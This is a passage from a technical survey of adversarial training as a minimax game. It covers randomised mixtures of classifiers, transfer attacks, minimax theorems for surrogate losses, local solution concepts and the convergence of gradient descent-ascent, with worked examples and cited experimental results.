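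$$\inf_\mu \max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_Q \inf_\mu\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The loss must lie between 0 and a fixed bound and be upper semicontinuous in the input. The result is then close to what Sion's theorem would give, because the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, the attacker's set of distributions is convex and compact, and Sion's theorem requires only one compact set. A best attack always exists. A best mixture exists if the weights form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them. Otherwise the trainer can still get arbitrarily close to the value, which Meunier and colleagues call an approximate equilibrium.

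Unlike Glicksberg's theorem, this one covers a loss that counts errors, provided that the networks are continuous and ties count as errors. It also covers image-text pairs, although Meunier and colleagues tested only images. The inputs can come from any metric space whose closed balls are compact. For an image perturbation $\delta$ and a text $t'$ that is $d(t,t')$ edits from the original $t$, one suitable distance is the larger of $\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon$ and $d(t,t')/k$. The ball of radius 1 around the original pair then contains exactly the attacks with an image budget of $\varepsilon$ and a text budget of $k$ edits. Adding the two terms instead gives the shared budget.

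In the previous section's example, each of the two classifiers gets every attacked input wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still fool both on the half of the inputs with label 1. Each of the other inputs can be moved left, which fools one classifier, or right, which fools the other, so the attack works half the time. The error falls from 1 to 3/4. An attacker who tosses a coin to pick the direction for each of those inputs can guarantee an error of 3/4, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

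To find good mixtures, Meunier and colleagues start with a fixed list of $L$ networks. The worst-case loss is a maximum of linear functions of the mixing probabilities, so it is convex in them. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst attack on the current mixture, measures every network's loss on it, and shifts probability away from networks with high loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss of the best mixture after $T$ rounds exceeds the optimum by at most $2\sqrt{L/T}$ plus twice the error in the attack search. With four networks, 6,400 rounds reduce the first term to 0.05. The guarantee relies on a near-perfect attack search, which Meunier and colleagues note is usually NP-hard.

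For neural networks, the training method is a heuristic. Most steps pick one network at random, attack the current mixture with PGD, and update that network on the attacked images. The remaining steps update the mixing probabilities. The experiments covered mixtures of one to four networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested with attacks adapted to random models.

| Networks in the mixture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
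|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 45.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 81.9% | 47.0% | about 4 times as long |
| 3 | 81.7% | 46.9% | about 8 times as long |
| 4 | 82.6% | 47.2% | about 12 times as long |

Nearly all of the gain came with the second network. The differences between two, three and four networks are too small to mean much, since each row is the better of only two runs. A mixture takes no more computation per query than a single network, because only one network runs at a time. But 1.6 points is a small gain for twelve times the training computation. Four networks may be too few, the heuristic may find poor mixtures, or the duality gap for these networks may have been small to begin with. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

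### One attack for a whole class of models

An attacker who moves first needs an attack that works on whatever model the trainer then chooses. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to attack models that the attacker can neither inspect nor query. The attacker knows only a class of models that contains the target, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data.

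The method trains two networks against each other. A generator takes an image, its label and random noise, and produces a perturbation within the budget. A classifier from a given model class learns to label the perturbed images correctly. If the generator reaches the max-min solution, every model in the class has a loss of at least the max-min value on its images, because the classifier has the lowest loss on them of any model in the class. Enlarging the class may add better classifiers, so the guaranteed loss can only stay the same or fall.

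Bose and colleagues prove that the order of play does not matter in this game if the loss is convex in the model's outputs, the generator can be any function within the budget, and the class of models is convex. The class of all classifiers and the class of linear classifiers on fixed features are both convex. Networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form a convex class, so the theorem motivates their main experiments but doesn't guarantee that the order of play is irrelevant in them.

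The attacks nevertheless carried over well to unfamiliar models. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained against a ResNet-18 produced error rates of 80% to 94% on four other architectures, compared with 74% to 87% for the best of four earlier attacks and 7% to 11% on clean images. It was far less effective against an adversarially trained network, whose error rose from 12.9% to 21.6%. Attacks that use the target's own weights are much stronger on such networks. In Meunier and colleagues' experiments, they raised the error of a single adversarially trained network to 54.4% with almost the same budget. The comparison is rough because the two networks were different, but it suggests how much the attacker gains by moving second.

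### If the attacker sees the draw

A mixed strategy works only as long as the attacker has to choose before learning which network will answer. If the attacker sees the draw first, the expected loss is the average of the networks' worst-case losses,

$$\int \varphi(\theta)\, d\mu(\theta) \;\ge\; \min_\theta \varphi(\theta).$$

If the attacker sees which network is drawn, the trainer does at least as well with the single best network, because an average loss can't be lower than the smallest loss in it. In the example with two models, the attacker causes a loss of 0.9 with probability 5/12 and 0.8 with probability 7/12. The average is about 0.84, which is worse than the 0.8 from always using model B.

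The networks need not be secret, because an attacker who has downloaded all of them still doesn't know which one a server will use for the next query. If the server draws one network and keeps using it, an attacker can work out from its answers which one it is. Even with a new draw for each query, an attacker can submit the same altered image repeatedly. If the image fools the mixture half the time, at least one of five submissions succeeds with probability 97%. The guarantee therefore limits the average loss over queries, but not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

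Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender loses by revealing its choice. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the altered image on a substitute model and then submits it to the target. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or one built to resist attacks, and the attacker chooses between the same two kinds of substitute. They ran nine attacks against 163 target models. For one iterative attack, called VNI-FGSM, the average error rates on ImageNet were:

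| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The attacker does better when the substitute and the target are of the same kind, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses an ordinary substitute 5.3% of the time, and the error is 36.07%. If the defender has to announce one kind of model, the best choice is a defended one, and the error rises to 36.41%.

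Across the nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. If the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Secrecy therefore helped only slightly. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing several different defences would help more, but they did not test this.

If the defender published the odds, 21.5% to 78.5%, and kept each draw secret, the attacker could still do no better than 36.07%, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees that limit. Their result doesn't show that a defender has to hide its policy, because the defender in their game announces one kind of model rather than the odds.

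In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) studied this arrangement in a different setting, where people change their own data to get a better decision. The classifier's owner publishes the distribution and draws a new classifier from it for each decision. They prove that the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one. On three tabular datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single classifier when changing one's data was neither very easy nor very hard.

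### Averaging outputs instead of drawing a network

With cross-entropy loss, the trainer can get the benefit of a mixture without hiding which network was drawn. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's output scores, so when several networks process the same attacked input, the loss of their averaged scores is at most the average of their losses. This holds for every allowed attack, so the averaged model's worst-case loss is no higher than the mixture's worst-case expected loss. The averaged model is deterministic, so there is no random draw for an attacker to observe, but every network has to run on every query.

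Averaging two classifiers' scores can give a strictly lower error than choosing between the classifiers by coin toss. In Meunier and colleagues' example, the two classifiers have the scores $-x-1/2$ and $x-1/2$, and predict 1 when the score is positive. The average score is $-1/2$ for every input, so the averaged classifier always predicts $-1$. Its error is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the coin toss, and the previous section showed that no classifier does better in this game.

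Averaging the scores of two networks doesn't always do as well as choosing between the networks at random when the loss counts errors, because that loss is not convex in the scores. If one network is right on an input and the other is wrong, their average can be wrong every time that input is queried, whereas choosing between them with equal probability would be right half the time.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network that performs much worse than either. Averaging their outputs avoids this problem when the loss is convex in the outputs, because the resulting loss is then no higher than the average of the two networks' losses. So with such a loss, if the trainer could choose any function from inputs to scores, rather than only a network's weights, the trainer's side of the game would meet the theorem's convexity condition.

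### Two classes and any classifier

For binary classification, the theorem over functions doesn't need a convex loss. Pydi and Jog proved it for a loss that counts errors, and the previous section gave a proof for finitely many examples. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of inputs with the label $-1$, and $P_1$ the distribution of inputs with the label $1$. An attack turns them into new distributions, $P_0'$ and $P_1'$.

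The Wasserstein-infinity distance $W_\infty$ between two distributions is the smallest $r$ for which someone could turn one into the other without moving any point farther than $r$. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can therefore reach exactly the distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals, the Wasserstein-infinity ball. The theorem is

$$\inf_f R^\varepsilon(f) \;=\; \sup_{\substack{W_\infty(P_0,P_0')\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(P_1,P_1')\le\varepsilon}}\; \inf_f R(f;P_0',P_1').$$

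On the left, the classifier is fixed first, and $R^\varepsilon(f)$ is its error under the worst attack. On the right, the attacker first chooses two attacked distributions, and the classifier is then chosen to minimize error on them. When both classes have probability densities, a best classifier and a best attack also exist. In some of the more general cases that Pydi and Jog treat, a best classifier may not exist, but there are always classifiers arbitrarily close to optimal.

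Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the theorem to surrogate losses, which replace the error count in training. These losses have the form $\phi(y f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the score and $\phi$ must be non-negative, non-increasing, lower semicontinuous, and approach zero as its argument grows. Two-class cross-entropy, $\phi(\alpha)=\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$, meets these conditions. The data need not have densities. An optimal score function and an optimal attack both exist, provided the scores may be infinite.

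Frank and Niles-Weed also give a test for optimality. A score function $f^*$ and an attack are both optimal exactly when

- no other attack within the budget raises the loss of $f^*$, and
- at almost every attacked input, $f^*$ gives the score that minimises the expected loss there, given how likely each class is at that input.

The previous section's example with a single, normally distributed feature passes this test for cross-entropy. The attack shifts every example by 0.5 towards the other class, which leaves the class means at 0.5 and $-0.5$. The best score at $x$ is then the log-odds of the classes, $f^*(x)=x$. Since this score rises with $x$, the worst attack on it lowers $x$ by 0.5 for one class and raises it by 0.5 for the other. This is the attack we started from, so the score and the attack form a saddle point.

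This test implies that every optimal attack is a worst-case attack on every optimal score function. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why attacks transfer between models. If two networks are close to optimal on the same data, an attack that is optimal for the data should work on both. They say that computing such attacks is an open problem.

With more than two classes, a deterministic classifier can have a gap, as the previous section showed with "pin", "pot" and "pea". Randomising removes it. Each pair of words shares a typo, and the classifier can answer with either word of the pair at random, so it is wrong about each word at most half the time. The attacker can turn each word into either of its two typos at random, which makes each typo equally likely to come from either word, so no classifier can be wrong less than half the time. The value is therefore 1/2, between the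 pure values of 1/3 and 2/3. With cross-entropy, a single deterministic model can replace the random choice by giving each word of the pair a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$. This is a small case of the theorem of Bose and colleagues, which allows any number of classes if the loss is convex.

### From the loss to the error

These theorems are about the best possible loss, but the trainer wants few errors. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) used the minimax theorems to work out how quickly the error rate approaches its optimum as the loss approaches its own.

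The answer depends on how confusing the optimal attack makes the data. Suppose that after the attack, the probability of the label 1 is at least $\alpha$ away from 1/2 at almost every input. Then Frank proves

$$R^\varepsilon(f) - R^\varepsilon_* \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha)}\,\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big).$$

The left side is the excess error under attack, meaning the error above the lowest achievable. The last bracket is the excess surrogate loss under attack. $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss at an input where the label 1 has probability $\eta$. For cross-entropy and $\alpha=1/4$, the factor in front is about 20. A model within 0.01 of the best possible loss is then within about 20 percentage points of the best possible error, which is a weak guarantee. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, the factor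 is $1/\phi(0)$, or about 1.44, so an excess loss of 0.01 means at most about 1.4 points of excess error.

As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the factor for cross-entropy grows without limit. No convex loss works for every data distribution, and Frank describes a distribution where convex losses fail. Both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so every classifier has an error of at least 1/2. Let $f_n$ give the score $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it gives $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, the loss of $f_n$ under attack approaches the best possible value. But for every $n$, the attacker can make $f_n$ misclassify every example by moving those with the label 1 to the centre and leaving almost all the others where they are.

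Frank calls such distributions atypical. When the data have densities, cross-entropy fails only if the distribution has essentially different optimal classifiers. For distributions with essentially one optimal classifier, Frank proves a bound that depends on how much of the attacked data lies where the two classes are almost equally likely.

### Networks of limited size

Networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form a convex class because it may take a larger network to represent the average of two networks' outputs. Gidel and colleagues asked how much larger that network must be in games where both players choose networks.

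The argument has three steps. First, the game has a value if the players may use averages or mixtures of networks and the payoff is convex-concave in the functions or distributions that the networks represent. Second, if the payoff is bilinear, finite averages come within $\epsilon$ of this value, using a number of networks proportional to the opponent's parameter count and, up to a logarithm, to $1/\epsilon^2$. Third, a single wider network with $Kp$ parameters can compute the average of $K$ networks with $p$ parameters each by running them side by side.

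Together these give an approximate equilibrium between two single networks with $p$ parameters each. Neither can lose by more than about $\epsilon$ to any smaller opponent with $p_\epsilon$ parameters, where $p_\epsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{p}$. An opponent of their own size may still be able to exploit them.

Because of the square root, the guarantee requires very large networks. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, $\epsilon=0.1$ against opponents with a million parameters takes networks with about $10^{14}$ parameters. The theorem still supports the general idea that larger networks behave more like a convex set, and that a pair of large networks can therefore come close to an equilibrium.

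The theorem is only suggestive for adversarial training because two of its assumptions don't hold there. It assumes a bilinear payoff, as in some games that train image generators, but cross-entropy is convex and not linear in the classifier's scores. It also assumes that the attacker is a network of limited size, whereas PGD searches for a new perturbation for every input.

### Image-text models

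In a model like CLIP with a fixed temperature, the loss depends on the weights only through the table of similarities between images and texts. Both halves of the contrastive loss are cross-entropies that use these similarities as scores, so the loss is convex in the table. If the trainer could choose any similarity for every possible attacked image and text, the trainer's side would meet the conditions of the minimax theorem, and letting the attacker randomise would close the gap between the min-max and max-min values.

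CLIP can't produce every table. It computes each similarity from two embeddings with $d$ coordinates, and a table of such products has rank at most $d$, meaning that at most $d$ of its rows are independent. Tables of limited rank do not form a convex set. Take $d=1$ and leave embeddings at any length, so that each image and each text is a single number and a similarity is their product. Then the model can produce either of these tables:

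$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of the two tables has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It has rank 2, so no model with $d=1$ can produce it. Cosine similarity has the same problem. With $d=1$ every cosine is 1 or $-1$, so no model can produce a table that contains a 0, but the average of two tables that models can produce may contain one.

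Limiting a model's rank can create a duality gap. Suppose a model with $d=1$, which represents each image and caption as a single number, has to match three images to three captions, and the attacker chooses which image to submit. The model matches an image with a positive number to the caption with the largest number, and an image with a negative number to the caption with the smallest. It never picks the middle caption, so every such model fails on at least one image. If the trainer moves first, the attacker submits that image and the error is 1. If the attacker moves first, the trainer picks a model that gets the submitted image right and the error is 0.

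Now suppose the trainer draws at random from three models, each of which fails on a different image. The expected error is 1/3, and an attacker can guarantee this error by submitting a random image. Averaging the models' similarity tables does better. Suppose each model assigns the numbers 1, $-1$ and 0 to its three captions in some order, and gives each image the same number as its caption. The average of the three tables has $2/3$ on the diagonal and $-1/3$ everywhere else, so every image matches its own caption. This table has rank 2, and a single model with $d=2$ can produce it by spacing the three captions evenly around a circle.

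The same method works in general. Concatenating two models' embeddings and dividing by $\sqrt2$ averages their similarities exactly and keeps unit-length embeddings at unit length. Averaging $K$ models this way takes embeddings with up to $Kd$ coordinates and an encoder large enough to compute them. So a trainer who widens the embedding can replace a mixture of CLIP models with one deterministic model that does at least as well on the contrastive loss.

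The rank problem comes from training both encoders at once. If the text encoder stays fixed, as in TeCoA, the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is linear in the image embedding, so averaging two image embeddings averages their similarities to every text. Cosine similarity complicates this slightly, because the average of two unit vectors is usually shorter than length 1 and must be rescaled. Rescaling multiplies all of an image's similarities by the same positive number, which can change the loss but not which text is most similar to the image.

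FARE fits the theorem better. Its loss, the squared distance between the new embedding and the original one, is convex in the new embedding, which can be any vector with $d$ coordinates. There are finitely many possible digital images, so an unrestricted image encoder is a list of embeddings, one for each image. The loss is convex in this list and linear in the attacker's distribution, which comes from a compact convex set. FARE with an unrestricted encoder therefore has no duality gap when the attacker randomises, even if the trainer does not. This argument does not cover actual encoders, which are networks of fixed size, because the average of two such networks is generally a network twice as large.

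## What counts as a local solution when there is no saddle point?

Many trainers want to deploy one deterministic network, but such a network may not form a saddle point with any single attack. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker kinds of solution, in which each player compares its current choice only with nearby ones. Below, $f(x,y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $x$ under the attack $y$, and $\varphi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$ is its worst-case loss.

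### Four definitions

A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a global minimax point if, for every allowed $x$ and $y$,

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{y'} f(x,y').$$

The left half means that $y^*$ is the worst attack on the weights $x^*$. The right half means that no other weights have a lower worst-case loss. Together, the two conditions define the exact solution of the adversarial training problem.

A local saddle point, or local Nash equilibrium, satisfies the saddle inequalities in a neighbourhood. For some $\delta>0$, and every $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

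$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\; f(x,y^*).$$

Here the trainer's alternatives face an attack that stays where it is. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, objected that in adversarial training the attacker sees the new weights and replies. In their local minimax point, $y^*$ is still a local maximum of the loss at $x^*$, but the trainer's alternatives now face a reply $z$. For every small enough $\delta$ and every $x$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$,

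$$\max_{\|z-y^*\|\le h(\delta)} f(x,z)\;\ge\; f(x^*,y^*).$$ The reply radius $h(\delta)$ can have any size relative to $\delta$, but it must shrink to zero as $\delta$ does.

At a stationary point, neither player has a feasible first-order improvement. For convex sets $X$ and $Y$ and a differentiable loss, this means that for every $x$ in $X$ and $y$ in $Y$,

$$\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*)^\top(x-x^*)\;\ge\;0\;\ge\;\nabla_y f(x^*,y^*)^\top(y-y^*).$$

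Away from the edges of the two sets, both gradients are zero.

Every saddle point is both a global minimax point and a local saddle point. Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, because the attacker's best reply to a move by the trainer is at least as good for the attacker as not moving. If the gradients are continuous, every local minimax point is stationary. If the trainer's gradient were not zero, the trainer could lower the loss with a small step downhill, and the attacker could not undo the decrease because the slope is almost the same at every nearby reply. Zhang and colleagues show that local saddle points, local minimax points and saddle points are the same in a convex-concave game.

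| Kind of solution | Does one always exist? | Meaning for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimax point | Yes, for a continuous loss on compact sets | No other weights have a lower worst-case loss |
| Local saddle point | No | No small change of weights lowers the loss on the current attacked examples, and no small change of attack raises it |
| Local minimax point | No | No small change of weights lowers the loss once the attacker has adjusted slightly |
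| Stationary point | Yes, for a smooth loss on compact convex sets | A small gradient step gains neither player anything to first order |

The existence of a stationary point follows from a fixed-point argument. Let each player take one gradient step and return to the allowed set:

$$(x,y)\;\mapsto\;\big(\Pi_X(x-\nabla_x f),\;\Pi_Y(y+\nabla_y f)\big).$$

This map is continuous and sends a compact convex set into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair unchanged. The unchanged pairs are exactly the stationary points, so a stationary point exists. Jiang and Chen (2022) state the same result in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, using variational inequalities.

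The function $\sin(x+y)$ has no local saddle point. It depends only on the sum, so when the attacker is at a local maximum, the trainer is too and can lower the loss by moving. But every pair with $x+y=\pi/2$ is a local minimax point, because the attacker can undo any small move by the trainer and keep the loss at 1.

Jin and colleagues also give a game without a local minimax point, $y^2-2xy$ with both variables between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker's local maxima are at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Against $y=1$, the trainer keeps gaining by raising $x$, and no nearby change in $y$ helps the attacker until $x$ reaches 1, where $y=1$ becomes the attacker's weakest choice. The game's stationary points are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and at each of them the attack is the weakest possible against those weights. At $(1,1)$ the loss is $-1$, while the attack $y=-1$ would raise it to 3. So a method that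 finds stationary points may return an attack that isn't even locally the strongest. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) explicitly allow this in the convergence guarantee of *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*.

### A solution that depends on the attacker's reply

Suppose the trainer chooses $x$ to minimize the loss $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$ and the attacker chooses $y$ to maximize it, with both variables between $-1$ and $1$. At $x=0$ the loss is $-y^2$, so the attacker's best choice is $y=0$. If $y$ stays at 0, the loss is $-x^2$, which the trainer can lower by moving $x$ in either direction. The origin is therefore not a local saddle point.

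Suppose instead that the attacker replies. For small $x$ the best reply is $y=\tfrac52x$, which gives a loss of

$$-x^2+\tfrac{25}{2}x^2-\tfrac{25}{4}x^2=\tfrac{21}{4}x^2.$$

Moving to $x=0.1$ lowers the loss to $-0.01$ against the old attack but raises it to 0.0525 once the attacker responds. The origin is both a local and the global minimax point. The square contains no local saddle point, so requiring one would rule out the best model.

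Where the loss curves strictly downwards in the attack, Jin and colleagues give a test based on second derivatives. In one dimension, a stationary point is a local minimax point if

$$f_{xx}-\frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}}>0.$$

The first term, $-2$, is the curvature in the trainer's variable when the attack is fixed. The attacker's response adds 12.5, so the total is 10.5.

If $f_{yy}=0$, second derivatives can't always determine whether a point is a local minimax point. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, give the example $-x^2+2xy$, which has a local minimax point at the origin because the attacker can respond to any small change in $x$ with $y=x/2$, bringing the loss back to 0. Adding $y^3$ leaves all first and second derivatives at the origin unchanged, but the attacker can then increase the loss at $x=0$ by raising $y$, so the origin is no longer a local minimax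 point.

### The best model may not be stationary

Now let $f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. At $x=0$ the loss is highest at $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, where it is 1. The worst-case loss is higher at any other $x$, because a positive $x$ raises the peak near $\pi$ and a negative $x$ raises the peak near $-\pi$. The global minimax points are therefore $(0,\pi)$ and $(0,-\pi)$.

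Neither point is stationary. The slope in $x$ is $0.2y$, or about 0.63 at $y=\pi$, so a trainer who sees only that attack will lower $x$. The attack at $-\pi$ then becomes stronger, but it is too far away to count as a local reply. The tie between these two distant attacks prevents the global minimax points from being local ones. Jiang and Chen prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if the worst attack is unique for all weights close to the solution.

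The same game has a local saddle point at about $(1,-2.94)$. The attack there is a local maximum, and raising $x$ further would lower the loss, but $x$ is already at its limit. The loss is 0.39, compared with 1 at the global solution. But an attacker who jumps to $y=3.34$ raises it to 1.65, the highest worst-case loss of any allowed weights. So a model can be locally optimal against the attack it trained on and still be the worst choice available by worst-case loss.

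For any pair, $f(x^*,y^*)\le\varphi(x^*)$, so the loss at a local solution is only a lower bound on the model's worst-case loss. A local solution covers only perturbations within some small, unknown radius of the one found, which in image models can be a tiny part of the allowed perturbations. For example, if every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image moves up or down by 4/255 at random, two such perturbations are about 8.6 apart in Euclidean distance.

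### Text, kinks and error counts

Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so a neighbourhood of a text with radius less than one edit contains only that text. Every edited caption is therefore automatically a local maximum of the loss. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, define local solutions for any closed sets, convex or not. Finite lists of texts qualify, but for them the definition rules out very little. For example, a model trained to a local minimum of the loss on one fixed set of misspelled captions forms a local saddle point with those captions, even if another typo makes it fail every time. If the attacker also perturbs images, a local solution guarantees only that no nearby image perturbation raises the loss for the current wording.

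One remedy is to let the attacker randomise over the list of texts. If text $i$ has weight $p_i$ and loss $\ell_i(x)$, the attacker maximises $\sum_i p_i\ell_i(x)$. Because this sum is linear in the $p_i$, a locally best choice of weights is also globally best, so the attacker cannot settle on one text while another on the list has a higher loss. The drawback is that the list can be long.

Ma and colleagues use this form for a problem with several categories of data, and their example also works for two typos with losses $x-x^3$ and $-x^3$. Both losses are 0 at $x=0$. If the attacker keeps all the weight on the second typo, the trainer can lower the loss by raising $x$. If the attacker can shift even a small weight $\epsilon$ to the first typo, the shift adds $\epsilon x$ to the loss, which is larger than $x^3$ for small positive $x$. With all the weight on the second typo, $x=0$ is therefore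 a local minimax point but not a local saddle point.

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, so Jiang and Chen use the slope in each direction, which still exists there. They need a weaker test for the trainer than for the attacker, because a local minimax point need not be a local saddle point. Some poor points pass this weaker test, such as $x=0$ for the loss $-|x|$, where moving in either direction immediately lowers the loss.

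If the loss counts errors, almost any pair of weights and attack is a local saddle point. Unless an attacked example lies exactly on a decision boundary, small changes to the weights or the attack leave every prediction unchanged, so the error count is constant nearby. Local definitions of a solution are therefore useful only for a loss that changes gradually, such as cross-entropy.

### Which notion suits adversarial training?

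Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, worked with local saddle points but left open whether they were a good concept, and noted that some might be bad solutions. Jin and colleagues argue for local minimax points because the attacker moves second. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about the right definition. They also show that, if the loss is upper semicontinuous in the attack, a local saddle point is a local minimax point whose weights stay optimal over one fixed neighbourhood, however small the attacker's reply radius. In the game $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, with weights $x$ and attack $y$, a reply radius of $\epsilon$ makes the origin optimal only among weights within about $4.8\epsilon$. This neighbourhood shrinks with the radius, so the origin is a local minimax point but not a local saddle point.

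For pixel attacks, local minimax points and local saddle points are often the same. Suppose the attack has pushed every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, and the gradient still points outwards for each one. If the gradient is continuous, this remains true after a small change of weights, so the best nearby attack stays the same. A local minimax point is then also a local saddle point, and in both cases the weights are locally optimal on fixed attacked images. The order of play matters locally only if some pixels end up inside their range or have a zero gradient.

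Other researchers have changed how far the attacker may move. Ma and colleagues narrow the definition to calm local minimax points, where the reply radius is at most a fixed multiple of the trainer's move. This makes the solutions easier to identify. Hu and Simchi-Levi build on it with a method that converges only to such points, provided the loss meets strong assumptions and the weights and perturbations are unconstrained. Zhang and colleagues instead broaden the definition to local robust points, where each player guards against small changes by the other and neither has to move first.

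In *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020), Mangoubi and Vishnoi limit the attacker's computing power instead of how far it can move. The attacker can follow a path of any length from the current attack, as long as the loss keeps rising along it. The trainer's weights must be approximately a local minimum of the highest loss that such paths reach. An approximate solution exists for every bounded loss whose second derivatives change gradually, if neither player has constraints. They also show that loosening the definition of a local saddle point doesn't guarantee a solution. In $\sin(x+y)$, some player can always gain about $\delta^2/2$ by moving a distance $\delta$, so ignoring gains below a threshold creates solutions only when $\delta$ is so small that any flat point qualifies.

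Mangoubi and Vishnoi acknowledge that their solution can fail against attackers whose methods do not stop at a local maximum. In the game $0.2xy-\cos y$, an attacker who climbs from $y=-2.94$ against $x=1$ stays at a loss of 0.39, while one who restarts elsewhere can reach 1.65. Attackers commonly run PGD from several random starting points, so this is a realistic threat.

For security, it is better to relax only the trainer's side and look for weights that locally minimize $\varphi$. The attacker may then use the whole budget, including every allowed text. In the same game, the only such weight is $x=0$, the global solution. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that finding the worst attack on given weights is NP-hard in general, and that using a local worst attack instead changes which weights count as optimal.

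## Can gradient-based training reach such a point?

A smooth game on compact convex sets always has a stationary point, but someone still has to find it. For one player, gradient descent does the job, because every small enough step downhill lowers the loss. The obvious version for two players is gradient descent-ascent. From the current pair, the minimiser steps down the slope in $x$ while the maximiser steps up the slope in $y$:

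$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t).$$

### Circling a saddle point

Let $f(x,y)=xy$, with $x$ and $y$ any real numbers. This game is convex-concave and its only saddle point is $(0,0)$. The slope in $x$ is $y$ and the slope in $y$ is $x$, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2 = (x_t-\eta y_t)^2+(y_t+\eta x_t)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

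Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. The step is at right angles to the line from the saddle point to the players' current position, so they land outside the circle around the saddle point that passes through that position.

A smaller step only slows the divergence. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, note that the matrix of this update has determinant $1+\alpha\beta$ for step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With non-negative step sizes the determinant is at least 1, so the update never shrinks the area of a set of starting points. Confining both players to the interval from $-1$ to $1$ doesn't help either, because they keep cycling inside the square.

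If the players take turns, so that the maximiser responds to the new $x$, the pair stays on an ellipse around the origin, but the average of its positions converges to the origin. The minimiser's rule gives $\eta y_t = x_t - x_{t+1}$, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_0-x_T)/(\eta T)$, which shrinks as $T$ grows. For convex-concave games with bounded gradients, a classical result also covers the average under simultaneous steps. But averaging a neural network's weights can ruin the network, as an earlier section showed.

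The extragradient method changes the step instead. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then moves from the original position using those slopes. For $f=xy$ the trial point is $(x-\eta y,\; y+\eta x)$, and the actual step leads to

$$\big((1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\;\; (1-\eta^2)y+\eta x\big).$$

The squared distance now changes by a factor of $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

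Shugart and Altschuler found that plain gradient descent-ascent also converges if some step sizes are negative. The minimiser uses step size $h$ while the maximiser uses $-h$, and they swap on the next step. Over the two steps, the cross terms cancel and both $x$ and $y$ are multiplied by $1-h^2$. A randomised version of this schedule converges for smooth convex-concave games in general.

With a step size of 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from the saddle point, 1,000 updates give:

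| Method | Distance from the saddle point |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Steps in turn | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Steps in turn, average position | at most about 0.02 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 |
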